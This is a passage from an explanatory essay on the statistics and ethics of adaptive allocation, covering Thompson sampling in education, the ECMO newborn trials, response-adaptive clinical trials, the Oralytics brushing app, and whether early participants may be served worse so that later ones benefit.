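where $r$ is the share of its ratings so far that were positive and $\tilde p$ is the random draw that ordinary Thompson sampling would use. Suppose one explanation helps 60% of students and nine others help 50%. Over 1,000 simulated students, the new rule produced an average of 55.3% positive ratings, compared with 53.5% for ordinary Thompson sampling and 51.0% for random choice.

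The faster rule can make a permanent mistake. If an explanation's first few ratings are all negative, $r$ is zero, so its score is zero and the system never shows it again. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen to the best explanation, and they suggest occasionally showing dropped ones again. This mistake harms later students, who miss a good explanation because of a few unlucky early ratings. The learning was only simulated, so the study can't show what would happen to early students in a real class.

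*A Bandit-Based Approach to Educational Recommender Systems* (De Kerpel, Thuy and Benoit, 2026) tested an exercise recommender offline, using stored data from an online maths tutor. Average skill gain was 15.2% higher with a system that used information about each student than with one that didn't. The gain was a model's estimate of what students knew, not a separate test score. No student received an exercise because of the system's recommendations, so there were no early users to compare with later ones.

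### Helping students can make the experiment less informative

A school may also want to know whether the two lessons differ and by how much, which is harder to determine with adaptive allocation. Rafferty, Ying and Williams (2019), in *Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments*, simulated trials that would detect a real difference 80% of the time if each student had an equal chance of getting either lesson. When Thompson sampling assigned the lessons, the detection rate fell to 57% for pass-or-fail results and 49% for scores that follow a bell curve.

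The rate falls because few students get the worse lesson, so its results remain uncertain. Doubling the number of students raised the rates to 79% and 69%. Each additional student helped less than the one before, because the system sent nearly all of them to the lesson it already favoured.

The estimates are also biased. In one set of simulations, the lessons had pass rates of 65% and 35%, but even after 968 students, the estimate for the worse lesson averaged only 28%. A lucky start evens out because more students get the lesson, but few students get a lesson after an unlucky start, so its results may stay too low.

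When the lessons were equally good, ordinary statistical tests wrongly found a difference in 9.4% of the adaptive trials, compared with 5.0% of the trials that assigned students to each lesson with equal probability. A school could therefore replace a lesson with one that is no better.

Still, an adaptive trial can give fewer students the worse lesson than a conventional one, even when it needs about twice as many students to detect the difference reliably. With the same two pass rates, Thompson sampling gave the worse lesson to an average of 15 out of 176 students. A school that randomly assigned the first 88 students and then gave everyone else the apparent winner would give the worse lesson to 45. If the school required a statistically significant result before choosing a winner, and otherwise picked one lesson at random for everyone else, the number would rise to 52.

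A bigger problem arises when early and late students differ. Suppose two lessons are equally good, but the first 100 students are weaker and pass 50% of the time, while the next 900 pass 70%. Each lesson goes to 50 of the early students. Lesson A happens to look better, so 850 of the later students get A and only 50 get B. A ends up with a pass rate of about 69% and B with 60%, though A is no better. If the later students had also been split evenly, both lessons would have had a pass rate of 68%.

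In the most extreme simulations by Rafferty and colleagues, where stronger students tended to arrive later, up to 95% of trials found a difference that didn't exist. When stronger students tended to arrive first, the trials found fewer false differences but also missed more real ones. A school could easily have this problem if diligent students do their homework early and others wait until the deadline.

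The researchers also applied the method to data from ten real educational experiments. Statistical power generally fell less than in the first simulations, and for one type of outcome it increased. The benefits to students were small too, partly because the versions being compared were often nearly equal.

One remedy is to start with optimistic estimates for both lessons. The first disappointing results then lower the estimate for the lesson just tried, so the system switches to the other. This raised the overall detection rate from 62% to 68% and only slightly reduced the benefit to students. Early students bear most of that reduction, because more of them get the worse lesson to make the final result more reliable.

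These problems also affect what teachers can learn from Amazon's course. The system assigned four of the twelve activities especially often to the last 200 students, and Bassen and colleagues suggest that these four may be the most effective. But an activity could also have become rare because the first few students who took it happened to do badly. Teachers could find out if the course kept assigning activities at random to a small share of students, as epsilon-greedy does, because the results for each activity would no longer depend on how the first few students did.

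## What happened to early patients in adaptive trials and health apps

Thompson sampling began in medicine. In 1933 the statistician William Thompson proposed comparing two treatments by assigning more new patients to whichever was doing better. According to *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, Thompson was concerned about "sacrificing patients" to the inferior treatment. Thompson sampling is now common in software, but doctors have seldom used it or similar methods, partly because of a 1980s trial with twelve newborns.

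### Twelve infants in Michigan

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) uses a simplified heart-lung machine to pump a baby's blood through an artificial lung and back into the body, so the baby's own lungs can rest. By the early 1980s, doctors at the University of Michigan and two other centres had tried it on 40 larger newborns who seemed certain to die, and 28 had survived. The Michigan doctors wanted a randomised trial, but they didn't want to withhold the machine from half the infants.

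In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) describe assigning treatments by a method called randomised play-the-winner. It works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. For each infant, the statisticians draw a ball at random to choose the treatment, then put it back. If the infant survives, they add a ball for the same treatment. If the infant dies, they add one for the other treatment.

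Every infant in the trial had an estimated 80% or greater chance of dying with conventional treatment. The first was assigned to ECMO and survived. The second had a one-in-three chance of conventional treatment, was assigned to it and died. The third therefore had a three-in-four chance of ECMO. That infant and the next seven were all assigned to ECMO and survived. The statisticians had by then added ten ECMO balls, and they stopped the draw under a rule set in advance. Two more infants then got ECMO. All 11 infants on ECMO lived, although one had a brain haemorrhage that caused severe neurological damage, and the only infant on conventional treatment died.

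If every infant would live with ECMO and die without it, this urn assigns an average of two infants in ten to conventional treatment, compared with five in a trial that splits them equally. But it has a 36% chance of assigning at most one, which is too few for a useful comparison. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that, in retrospect, it would have been better to start with two or three balls of each kind. Starting with three of each lowers that chance to 13%, but an average of three infants die instead of two.

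### Whether the first trial had settled the question

Bartlett and colleagues concluded that they had proved ECMO's advantage, but doctors at two Harvard hospitals in Boston were not convinced. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, explains that the trial showed almost nothing about how such infants fared on conventional treatment. The only infant given conventional treatment had also been the sickest in the trial. Another hospital had meanwhile reported that all 15 of its infants with a similar lung condition survived on a modified form of conventional treatment.

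The Boston doctors ran their own trial. In their records for 1982 and 1983, 11 of 13 comparable infants had died, so they expected a large difference and wanted to limit the number of deaths. They gave both treatments equally often until four infants had died on one of them, then gave every later infant the other. Four of the ten infants on conventional treatment died, while all nine on ECMO survived. The next 20 infants all got ECMO, and 19 survived.

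Ware preferred this sudden switch to a gradual change in the odds because, with a gradual change, doctors may spend a long time occasionally giving infants the treatment that looks worse. But the switch didn't save many infants from conventional treatment. An ordinary trial with ten infants in each group would have had enough statistical power to detect the difference Ware's group expected, and would have assigned nearly the same infants to nearly the same treatments. The group had rejected that design because eight or more of the ten controls might have died.

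Royall (1989), in *Comment*, objected that no baby in Boston should have been in the control group. Ware had defended ending randomisation by calculating, from the first 19 infants, that ECMO had an 89% probability of being better and a 1% probability of being worse. Royall did the same calculation for the first ten infants in the earlier Michigan trial and got 90% and 1%. So if Ware's figures justified ending randomisation, the Boston trial should not have randomised infants in the first place. Donald Berry, another statistician, agreed in a reply printed after Ware's article that the earlier evidence had been ample.

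Royall's figures are correct, but they depend heavily on the starting assumption that every survival rate under conventional treatment, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely. Under that assumption, nine survivors out of nine on ECMO look impressive even without a comparison. The same method still gives a 73% probability that ECMO is better if the Michigan control infant is left out.

The old hospital records also favored ECMO, but they were a poor guide to the size of the benefit. They suggested that about two of the ten Boston controls would live, and six did. Royall was probably right that ECMO was better, but the Boston doctors were right that nobody knew by how much. Four controls died while the trial was finding out. If the ten had survived at the same rate as the 29 infants on ECMO, fewer than one of them would have died on average.

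In both trials, doctors asked for consent only after treatments had been randomly assigned, and only from parents whose infants had been assigned ECMO. The other parents had no say, and Royall considered it a grave error that they never learned that chance had ruled out a promising treatment for their child.

British doctors then ran a much larger trial with equal allocation throughout and published it in 1996. REF's *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in newborn babies*, a case study for Britain's national assessment of university research, reports that 63 of 93 infants allocated to ECMO survived, compared with 38 of 92 allocated to conventional care. Recruitment ended two months early because an independent committee monitoring the results saw a clear advantage for ECMO. The benefit was still apparent when the children were seven. If the 92 infants in the control group had survived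 at the same rate as the ECMO group, about 24 more would have lived.

A committee of this kind lets a trial continue while the doctors treating patients don't know the results. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* (1976) explains why that helps. A trial that shows one treatment is better would have been almost as convincing if the last patient on the worse treatment had received the better one. The same argument applies to the patient before, and so on. Doctors who followed the results and always chose the best treatment for the next patient might therefore never finish a trial. Keeping the results from them solves this problem, but it doesn't improve the last patients' treatment.

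### Adaptive allocation with 200 patients

Researchers hardly used adaptive allocation for twenty years after the Michigan trial, according to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020). One exception was a 1994 trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, which began with a period designed to ensure enough control patients. More recent examples include I-SPY 2, a cancer trial, and REMAP-CAP, a pneumonia trial that its organisers adapted for COVID-19.

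Robertson and colleagues simulated trials of two treatments, one that works for 25% of patients and one that works for 35%. They repeated each trial 10,000 times. "Drift" in the table means that the worse treatment goes to over 20 more patients than the better one.

| How 200 patients get their treatment | Average number on the worse treatment | Chance of drift | Average successes |
|---|---|---|---|
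| Coin toss for each patient | 100 | 6.9% | 60 |
| Play-the-winner urn | 93 | 1.1% | 61 |
| Slowed Thompson sampling | 75 | 3.8% | 63 |
| Thompson sampling | 53 | 13.7% | 65 |
| Better treatment for everyone | 0 | 0% | 70 |

Thompson sampling achieves half of the possible improvement, but it is also the most likely to drift toward the worse treatment. In the unluckiest 2.5% of trials, at least 191 of the 200 patients got the worse treatment. This happens when the better treatment fails a few times early on, so that few later patients get it.

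The slowed version gives the better-looking treatment with probability

$$\frac{P^c}{P^c + (1-P)^c}, \qquad c = \frac{i}{2n}$$

where $P$ is the current probability that this treatment is better, $i$ is the patient's place in the sequence and $n$ is the total number of patients. If $P$ is 90%, ordinary Thompson sampling gives the next patient a 90% chance of that treatment. The slowed version gives patient 50 a 57% chance and patient 200 a 75% chance. It reduces drift by relying less on the first results, and the price is that fewer patients get the better treatment.

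The severity of the drift depends on the size of the trial and the gap between treatments. With 654 patients, enough for a trial with equal allocation to detect the difference 80% of the time, Thompson sampling drifts in 4.2% of trials. It produces 220 successes, compared with 196 under equal allocation and a maximum of 229. If the better treatment works for more than about 40% of patients, a trial of 200 is more likely to become this lopsided when a coin toss assigns each patient than under any of the adaptive rules. Thall, Fox and Wathen (2015) criticize adaptive allocation in *Statistical controversies in clinical research*, and in Thall's simulations the chance of drift reached 43%. Robertson and colleagues reply that this result applies to Thompson sampling with a small sample, and that other adaptive rules hardly drift.

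They give a similar answer on statistical power. Thompson sampling reduces it, as Rafferty and her colleagues found for lessons, but a trial can instead aim for a fixed split that depends on the success rates $p_0$ and $p_1$:

$$\text{share on treatment 1} = \frac{\sqrt{p_1}}{\sqrt{p_0}+\sqrt{p_1}}$$

This split minimizes expected failures for a given level of power. In simulations that Robertson and colleagues cite, trials that aimed for it had at least as much power as trials with equal allocation. But with success rates of 25% and 35%, it gives the better treatment to only 54% of patients. In the trial of 200, that adds about one success compared with equal allocation. In a two-treatment trial, it is hard for adaptive allocation to benefit patients greatly while keeping the evidence well protected.

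These rules do little to help the first patients. Someone who joins before any results arrive has the same chance of getting the worse treatment as in an ordinary trial. If results take a long time, this may apply to most patients. For example, if five people join each week and the outcome is known after six months, 130 people will start treatment before doctors have any results.

### The case against adaptive allocation

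Hey and Kimmelman (2015), in *Are outcome-adaptive allocation trials ethical?*, call equal allocation the default and most efficient scheme and deny that adaptive allocation has an ethical advantage in trials of two treatments. A less efficient trial needs more patients. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, points out that an adaptive trial may give the worse treatment to more patients than an equal-allocation trial would, even if they are a smaller share of the total.

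Whether that happens depends on the rule. The urn in the simulations gives 46.5% of patients the worse treatment, so if the trial has to be 8% larger, more people get the worse treatment than the 100 who would in a trial that split 200 patients equally. Thompson sampling is much less open to this objection, because it gives only about 97 patients the worse treatment even in a trial of 654.

Sim also argues that adaptive allocation comes too late to help the first patients and is unfair to some of the last, who still get a treatment that most of the evidence is against. Royall thought that a doctor with enough evidence to lower the chance of assigning a treatment should stop giving it altogether. Designers can partly do this by dropping a treatment once its probability falls below a set level, as *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes, but this still doesn't help the first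 patients.

Sim notes that patients can't all protect themselves by joining late, because somebody has to supply the early results. The sickest patients often can't wait, so they may be the ones who join while the odds of getting each treatment are still equal.

Robertson and colleagues point out that equal allocation isn't always the most efficient, and that in trials with several treatments an adaptive rule can sometimes improve both the evidence and the patients' results. But they don't defend adaptive allocation in general. They also think the choice between the two depends on how many people have the disease. Suppose Thompson sampling helps five more of the 200 trial patients but makes doctors one percentage point more likely to choose the worse treatment afterwards. If the treatments' success rates differ by ten percentage points, one fewer of every 1,000 later patients will be treated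 successfully. The adaptive trial then does more good overall if there are fewer than 5,000 later patients, as there may be with a rare childhood cancer, but the equal trial is clearly better for heart disease, which affects far more people.

Both sides accept that changes in the patients over time can bias an adaptive trial's results. In one simulation of 100 patients with two equally good treatments, the success rate gradually rose by 24 percentage points. Trials using a rule designed to help as many participants as possible then wrongly found a difference almost 25% of the time, instead of 5%. Rules that always keep enough patients in the control group were much less vulnerable.

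Designers commonly look for such problems by simulating the whole trial many times before it starts, and they adjust the final test if it gives too many false positives. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 guidance on adaptive trials covers these simulations. Robertson and colleagues warn that simulations guarantee nothing about situations they didn't include.

### When caution is hardest on the first patients

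In the first trial of a new cancer drug, early patients may get too little of the drug. Nobody knows yet which dose is dangerous, so doctors start with a very low one and raise it in steps. Under the traditional "3+3" rule, three patients get the lowest dose. If none has a serious side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and doctors raise it only if none of those three has a serious side effect. If two or more patients at a dose have serious side effects, doctors stop raising it.

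Suppose the first four doses would shrink the tumours of 0%, 2%, 5% and 15% of patients. If three patients get each dose, an expected 0.66 of the twelve benefit. Giving all twelve the fourth dose would raise that to 1.8, but at the start nobody knows whether that dose is safe. For patients with no other effective treatment left, a dose too low to help can be as bad as a harmful one.

Doctors could move faster by giving each low dose to only one patient, so that three people instead of nine would get the three weakest doses. But a dose that seriously harmed 40% of patients would have a 60% chance of causing no serious harm in a single patient, compared with a 31% chance of passing the 3+3 test. The next patients would bear the extra risk, because they would get an even higher dose.

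Unlike the long course that Amazon's early students got, a very low dose rarely helps the person who takes it, and it provides little evidence about whether a higher dose would work.

### An app that learns when to send a reminder

Mistakes do much less harm when the treatment is a message on a phone. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Participants got an electric toothbrush with sensors. Before each person's usual morning and evening brushing times, a learning system decided whether to send a prompt. Its reward was based on seconds of good brushing, adjusted for the effect of prompts on later behaviour, since people may start to ignore prompts if they get too many.

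The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. About five people joined every two weeks, and each took part for 70 days, which meant 140 decisions per person.

The designers had little information for a warm start. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) explains that they had records of 32 people's brushing over 28 days, but none of those people had received messages, so the records did not show whether messages help. The team also ran a pilot with ten people in spring 2023, according to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024).

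In the main trial, the system started from the assumption that a prompt would add about 53 seconds of brushing if the person had opened the app the day before, and would otherwise make no difference on average. These guesses were very uncertain, and the 53-second estimate had a standard deviation of 56 seconds.

The system used a version of Thompson sampling and updated its policy every Sunday. Trella and colleagues modified the rule so that the probability of sending a prompt changed smoothly with the estimated benefit. Without this change, small random differences in the data could have led to very different policies if someone repeated the trial.

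They also trained a single policy on everyone's results. Brushing varies so much between sessions, with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, that one person's 140 decisions could measure the average effect of a prompt only to within about 10 seconds, compared with about 1.2 seconds for the results of 72 people.

Sharing results also helped early participants. The first five people spent their first week with a policy based only on the designers' assumptions. By their tenth and last week, about 25 people had joined, and the policy used results from all of them.

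### Keeping the app running without changing the trial

The researchers had registered the design in advance, so they couldn't simply repair the learning system in the middle of the trial if it went wrong. They also didn't control all of its data. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) explains that a third party ran the app and the system that supplied the toothbrush data. Trella and colleagues therefore prepared automatic fallbacks for three kinds of failure:

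- If a phone didn't receive new instructions, it followed the last ones it had. Every morning the system drew up a schedule for the next 70 days, so there was always something to follow.
- If the system couldn't draw up a schedule properly, it sent prompts at random with a 50% chance each time.
- If data were missing or damaged, the system stored them but didn't learn from them.

In Trella and colleagues' trial of 79 participants, the learning system went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 people, and for two days in January 2024, affecting 24. Their phones kept using the old schedules. Database failures led to random prompts for one person on each of two occasions and for five people on a third. The team excluded seven participants from its analysis because an engineering fault had saved their data incorrectly.

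The fallbacks kept the trial going, but they didn't protect everyone equally well. A phone downloaded its new schedule only when its owner opened the app, so people who rarely opened it could keep getting prompts from an old policy while others benefited from the latest one. The people who rarely opened the app may have been the ones who most needed encouragement.

### Whether the first participants brushed less

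For each of 16 situations, Trella and colleagues simulated 500 trials in which prompts had no effect, to see how often chance alone would produce the pattern seen in the real trial. The system had learned that a prompt helps in the evening if a person has been brushing badly, has had few prompts lately and didn't open the app the day before. It had also learned that prompts don't help in the morning if someone already brushes almost ideally, has had more prompts and is using the app. In a third situation, its growing confidence in prompts was probably due to chance.

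Trella and colleagues don't compare the first participants with the last, and the trial had no control group because everyone used the learning system. But another of their simulations provides an indirect comparison. They modeled each of the 72 people with usable data, then reran the trial 500 times with the shared policy and 500 times with a separate policy for each person. Someone with a separate policy is always in the position of a first participant, because the policy can't learn from anyone else's results.

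With missed sessions counted as zero, these people brushed for an average of 69.4 seconds per session, compared with 69.7 seconds under the shared policy. Among people who brushed relatively little, there was practically no difference. Being first therefore probably reduced participants' brushing very little. This is weak evidence, though, because in the simulation's models a prompt never makes anyone brush less, so the simulation couldn't detect harm from annoying messages.

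A second phase of Oralytics, with a control group, was due to start in spring 2025. Researchers have also run trials of learning systems that encourage physical activity or help people take their medicine, manage pain or reduce cannabis use. Gazi and colleagues consider the recent trials promising, including several published in 2025, but warn that badly delivered messages can make people remove an app.

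## Whether early users may be served worse for the sake of later ones

The first people to use Oralytics probably lost almost nothing by joining early. In the Boston ECMO trial, four infants died on conventional treatment while doctors were learning that ECMO was better. In both cases, later patients stood to gain from what was learned from earlier ones. Philosophers, doctors and statisticians disagree about when that justifies giving someone worse treatment.

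### Adding up everyone's results

A utilitarian adds up the gains and losses of everyone affected and chooses whatever gives the best total. Whether a student comes early or late doesn't matter to a utilitarian, since a pass is worth as much to student 9 as to student 900. A school that refuses to experiment also harms the later students who would have passed with a better lesson. Sim calls this utilitarian approach collective ethics. Its opposite, individual ethics, requires a doctor to do the best for each patient at the time of treatment.

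In the original two-lesson example, lesson A passes 60% of students and lesson B either 70% or 40%. Trying B on fifty of the first hundred students gains 5 expected passes if B is good and loses 10 if B is bad. If the school had only those hundred students, the trial would be worthwhile only if B had at least a two-thirds chance of being good. With 1,000 students, a 9.5% chance is enough, because the other 900 gain 90 passes if B is good and lose nothing if it is bad. With 10,000 students, 1% is enough.

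The utilitarian answer therefore depends on how many later users the school counts. Colton (1963), in *A Model for Selecting One of Two Medical Treatments*, built this number into the design of clinical trials, and the statistician Francis Anscombe did the same that year. Statisticians call it the patient horizon. In Colton's model, $N$ patients have a disease. The trial gives each of two treatments to $n$ of them, and the rest get whichever treatment did better. If $\delta$ is the average loss from the worse treatment, the expected total loss is

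$$\delta\,\big[\,n + (N-2n)\,P(\text{wrong choice})\,\big]$$

The trial with fifty students per lesson is an example, with $N = 1{,}000$ and $n = 50$. The designer doesn't know the gap between the treatments in advance, so Colton assumes that it comes from a bell curve centred on zero. The best share of patients to put on each treatment is then

$$\frac{n}{N} = \frac{1}{3+\sqrt{9+4R}}, \qquad R = \frac{N\sigma_0^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

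where $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of the possible gaps and $\sigma$ that of individual results. For lessons with pass rates near 60% and a $\sigma_0$ of ten percentage points, the formula gives these trial sizes:

| Students counted | Students in the trial | Share of all students |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 159 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 625 | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 6,860 | 0.7% |

As the school takes more students into account, the share of them in the trial falls, but the number in the trial rises roughly with $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the total number of students. Half of those in the trial get the worse lesson, which is about 3,430 students out of a million.

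The trial never includes more than a third of the patients. If $2n$ of the $N$ patients are in the trial and the gap between the treatments is tiny, the trial's advantage over a blind guess grows with $\sqrt{n}$, but only the $N-2n$ patients outside the trial benefit from it. The product $(N-2n)\sqrt{n}$ is largest when $n$ is a sixth of $N$, which puts a third of the patients in the trial. Colton found that letting trials stop as soon as the results were clear enough increased the net gain by 11.5% to 25.3% in his comparisons.

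He took $N$ to be limited because a new drug will eventually replace the winner, but somebody still has to choose the number. A company might count only its own customers, while a health service that publishes its results could count patients all over the world. The choice of whom to count isn't a mathematical one, so a designer who wants to run a risky trial can justify it by counting more people.

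A more serious objection is that the formula puts no limit on what one person may lose. It is the same whether $\delta$ is a failed test or a death. A utilitarian can give severe losses extra weight, but if that weight is finite, the benefits to enough later users will still outweigh them. The distinction between persons is central to Sim's individual ethics. A patient who dies in a trial gets nothing back when someone else recovers. The objection is much weaker for a health app that learns a separate policy for each user, because the same person bears the early losses and gets the later benefits.

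Utilitarians can reply that the later patients are separate persons too, and that some of them will die if nobody runs the trial. This reply is strong when the early loss is small or the later benefit is likely, but much weaker when a very large horizon makes up for a very small chance of success.

### Using someone merely as a means

Immanuel Kant held that nobody may treat another person merely as a means. The word "merely" leaves room for ordinary uses of other people, such as a student learning French from a teacher who has agreed to it and is paid. *Beyond Primum Non Nocere*, a paper on harm in medicine, argues that a doctor who destroys tissue to cure a patient may also be respecting the rule, provided the patient takes a real part in the decision and the doctor isn't sacrificing the patient solely for outside ends such as "aggregate social utility".

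Exploration can come close to such a sacrifice. If lesson B is equally likely to be good or bad, its expected pass rate is 55%, compared with 60% for A. A student who gets B instead of A gives up five percentage points of expected pass rate for the sake of later students. But if B has a two-thirds chance of being good, its expected pass rate is also 60%, so the student loses nothing in expectation. The means objection therefore doesn't apply to every early failure. It never applies to the greedy algorithm, even when a choice turns out badly, because that algorithm always picks the lesson that looks best for the current student.

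Medical training raises the same problem, with a human learner in place of the algorithm. In 2005 the philosophers Le Morvan and Stock argued that medicine conflicts with Kant's ideal because doctors can acquire certain skills only by practising on live patients, and they are less good at first. Some patients must therefore serve as means to a doctor's future skill. Le Morvan and Stock considered several ways of reconciling this with Kant's ideal and found that none worked. One is to say that the trainee also wants to help the patient. They thought this plausible for the trainee but not for the supervisor, who could often have done the operation better.

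A surgeon can operate on many patients while still learning to use a surgical robot. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, a systematic review, reports that a surgeon typically needs about 5 to 20 operations with the robot to become proficient, and that the whole learning curve may take 100 to 250. The review also cites an argument that hospitals usually require far fewer supervised operations than a surgeon needs to become proficient.

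In *Why the Kantian ideal survives medical learning curves; and why it matters*, Brecher replies that Le Morvan and Stock misunderstand Kant's idea of autonomy. Kantian autonomy concerns the rules that a rational person would lay down for everyone, including themselves, and has little to do with getting what one wants. Brecher argues that being a patient only makes sense if there are doctors, and there can't be skilled doctors without learning curves, so a rational patient has to accept that learning curves exist.

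This seems right, but it justifies only the unavoidable part of the risk. If a trainee could make the first twenty mistakes on a simulator, a patient who wants skilled surgeons has no reason to suffer one of them instead. Likewise, a designer who could have given a learning system a warm start but didn't can't tell the first users that their losses were necessary. Accepting that somebody has to go first also doesn't mean agreeing to go first without being told.

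An algorithm differs from a trainee surgeon in two ways that affect the argument. It has no motives, so nobody can say that it was trying to help the patient as well as learn. The designer is in the supervisor's position, knowingly handing a person over to an inexperienced system. On the other hand, a hospital can copy a trained policy from another hospital and use it at once if the patients are similar, whereas every new surgeon needs new early patients, so one group of early users may be enough for everybody.

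### Assigning people by chance while experts disagree

Medical researchers have mostly relied on a narrower rule. Many ethicists think doctors may assign patients to treatments by chance only while there is genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. Otherwise, some patients would get a treatment that their own doctor believes is worse. They might also miss the best proven treatment, which *The ethics of clinical trials* says patients should get whenever feasible.

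*Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (Freedman, 1987) showed that the usual version of this rule would stop almost every trial. If equipoise means that the evidence is exactly balanced, which Freedman calls theoretical equipoise, the slightest new evidence ends it. Suppose B has a two-thirds chance of being the 70% lesson, so that A and B look equally good. If the first student to take B fails, that chance falls to a half and B's expected pass rate falls to 55%. If the student passes, the expected pass rate rises to 63%, so either result ends the balance.

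Freedman thinks keeping the results secret from the doctors doesn't help. He compares a doctor who agrees not to see interim results with one who fails to call the laboratory for a patient's test result. He also rejects the statistician Paul Meier's suggestion that most people would willingly give up "a modest expected gain" so that others could learn something valuable. Freedman says some would, but probably too few to fill the trials, and very ill patients may be the least inclined to be altruistic.

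His alternative is clinical equipoise, which exists as long as the expert community honestly disagrees. A doctor may strongly prefer B and still enrol patients if competent colleagues prefer A. The trial must also have a reasonable chance of settling the dispute. Clinical equipoise ends when the results are so strong that no open-minded expert who knew them would still favour A.

Freedman considers the objection that these doctors would choose B for their own families. He replies that good medicine rests on professional consensus and that a private hunch, however strong, carries no moral weight. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody, two critics of equipoise, think the whole debate wrongly assumes that researchers owe participants the same care that doctors owe patients (described in Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*). Their view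 would remove the conflict for trials, but it is hard to apply to a course or an app that people use because they want the service.

Freedman's reply about hunches also works less well for a learning system. The system calculates its estimate from recorded results after each case, and anyone with the data can check the calculation. If it estimates a 90% chance that one treatment is better, and the designer uses that figure to change the odds of assignment, the designer can't easily tell the next patient that the figure means nothing.

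Sim distinguishes two ways of dealing with this. In the first, which he finds in Scott Saxman's work, early results upset equipoise at once, and the trial then raises patients' odds of getting the treatment that looks better. This is open to Royall's objection that evidence strong enough to justify changing the odds is also strong enough to justify no longer giving the treatment that looks worse.

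The second comes from the philosopher Alex London, who argues that if responsible experts recommend each treatment, a doctor could properly give a patient either one outright, so it can't be wrong to assign them at random, whatever the odds. London sees the changing odds as a model of an ideal health system in which experts gradually change their minds. A patient with a 90% chance of getting B is like someone who picks a doctor at random when nine in ten doctors recommend B. Robertson and colleagues similarly dispute two assumptions behind the charge that adaptive trials break equipoise: that the odds represent one person's beliefs, and that equipoise requires an even balance.

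London's argument shows that equipoise can survive an update after every case, but not that it always does. Thompson sampling sets the odds of assigning a treatment by the probability that it is better, without counting how many experts would agree. When that probability reaches 98%, half of the experts may still be unconvinced, or none may be. A designer who relies on clinical equipoise therefore needs to ask experts when they would give up on an option, and drop the option at that point. An adaptive trial that is too small to settle the dispute fails Freedman's second condition, even if its participants do well.

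An option can also be ahead on the system's reward without being better overall. In Amazon's course, short sequences were well ahead on the reward, but some students felt that they had been taught too little. Heynemann and colleagues use the philosopher Fred Gifford's distinction between whether a treatment produces a certain outcome more often and whether it is the better treatment for these patients. They think equipoise is most useful for the second question, which includes side effects and quality of life. They conclude that equipoise still matters in newer kinds of trial but is harder to determine there, so reviewers also need other ethical tools.

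Outside medicine, there may be no expert disagreement to rely on. Teachers may disagree about two lessons, but nobody has an opinion on most of the 479,001,600 possible orders of twelve activities. This ignorance isn't equipoise, because no responsible teacher recommends a random order. Experts can still check each action. *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* takes clinical equipoise to require that everyone gets at least competent care and that taking part doesn't systematically disadvantage people. If every activity is competent teaching, the first requirement is at least partly met, but the second still depends on how the system combines the activities.

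### Whether a random order of arrival is fair

Even if a trial is acceptable, someone may ask why student 1 should bear the risk rather than student 900. One answer is that nobody chose student 1, and if students arrive in random order, each has the same chance of being early.

Suppose lesson B is equally likely to be good or bad. With the trial, the first hundred students have a 57.5% chance of passing on average, and the other 900 have a 65% chance. Before students know whether they will be among the first hundred, each has a 64.25% chance, compared with 60% if the school never tries B. Every student who cared only about passing would therefore vote for the trial in advance. This argument is strong because it justifies the trial to each student separately, without weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

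Sim examines the argument using the philosopher John Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, in which any result of a fair procedure, such as a fair bet, is fair. An adaptive trial seems to qualify because it applies the same rule to every participant, using the evidence available at the time. But Sim thinks the results need a separate justification when people who are otherwise alike have such different prospects. Christopher Palmer, who defends adaptive trials, replies that medical progress means treating tomorrow's patients better than today's. Sim answers that nobody decides when people fall ill, whereas an investigator designs the trial and is responsible for how it distributes the benefits.

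Sim is right about who is responsible, but unequal prospects aren't always unfair. If two new lessons pass 50% and 70% of students, the school could treat all 1,000 students equally by assigning each one a lesson by coin toss, which would give everyone a 60% chance of passing. In the trial of fifty students per lesson, the first hundred have the same 60% chance, and the rest have about 69.6%. Equal treatment would therefore lower the later students' chances without improving those of the early students.

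*Does Personalized Allocation Make Our Experimental Designs More Fair?* (Picard, 2023) treats conventional and adaptive trials as extremes of one model. An experimenter who cares only about equal chances should run a conventional trial, and one who cares only about participants' results should run an adaptive one. Picard suggests that mixtures of the two may be better when people hold different values. Picard also cites a Dutch survey in which about a third of voters agreed, at least to some extent, that policy experiments are unfair because they treat people unequally for a time.

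The argument from random arrival fails if the sickest patients join a trial first or the keenest customers sign up for an app on the first day. If the students who most urgently need the course always enrol first, their chance is 57.5%, not 64.25%. That is less than the 60% they would have had without the trial, so they have no reason to vote for it. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, ask when the burden of exploration falls disproportionately on one group.

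Leaving a group out of early testing can also be unfair. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* reports that women and ethnic minorities have long been under-represented in trials, and that women have notably more adverse drug reactions. Both groups escaped some of the early risk, but doctors learned less about how to treat them. The same paper notes that drug companies have moved many trials to developing countries. If participants there can't afford the drug afterwards, they bear the early risk without becoming later users.

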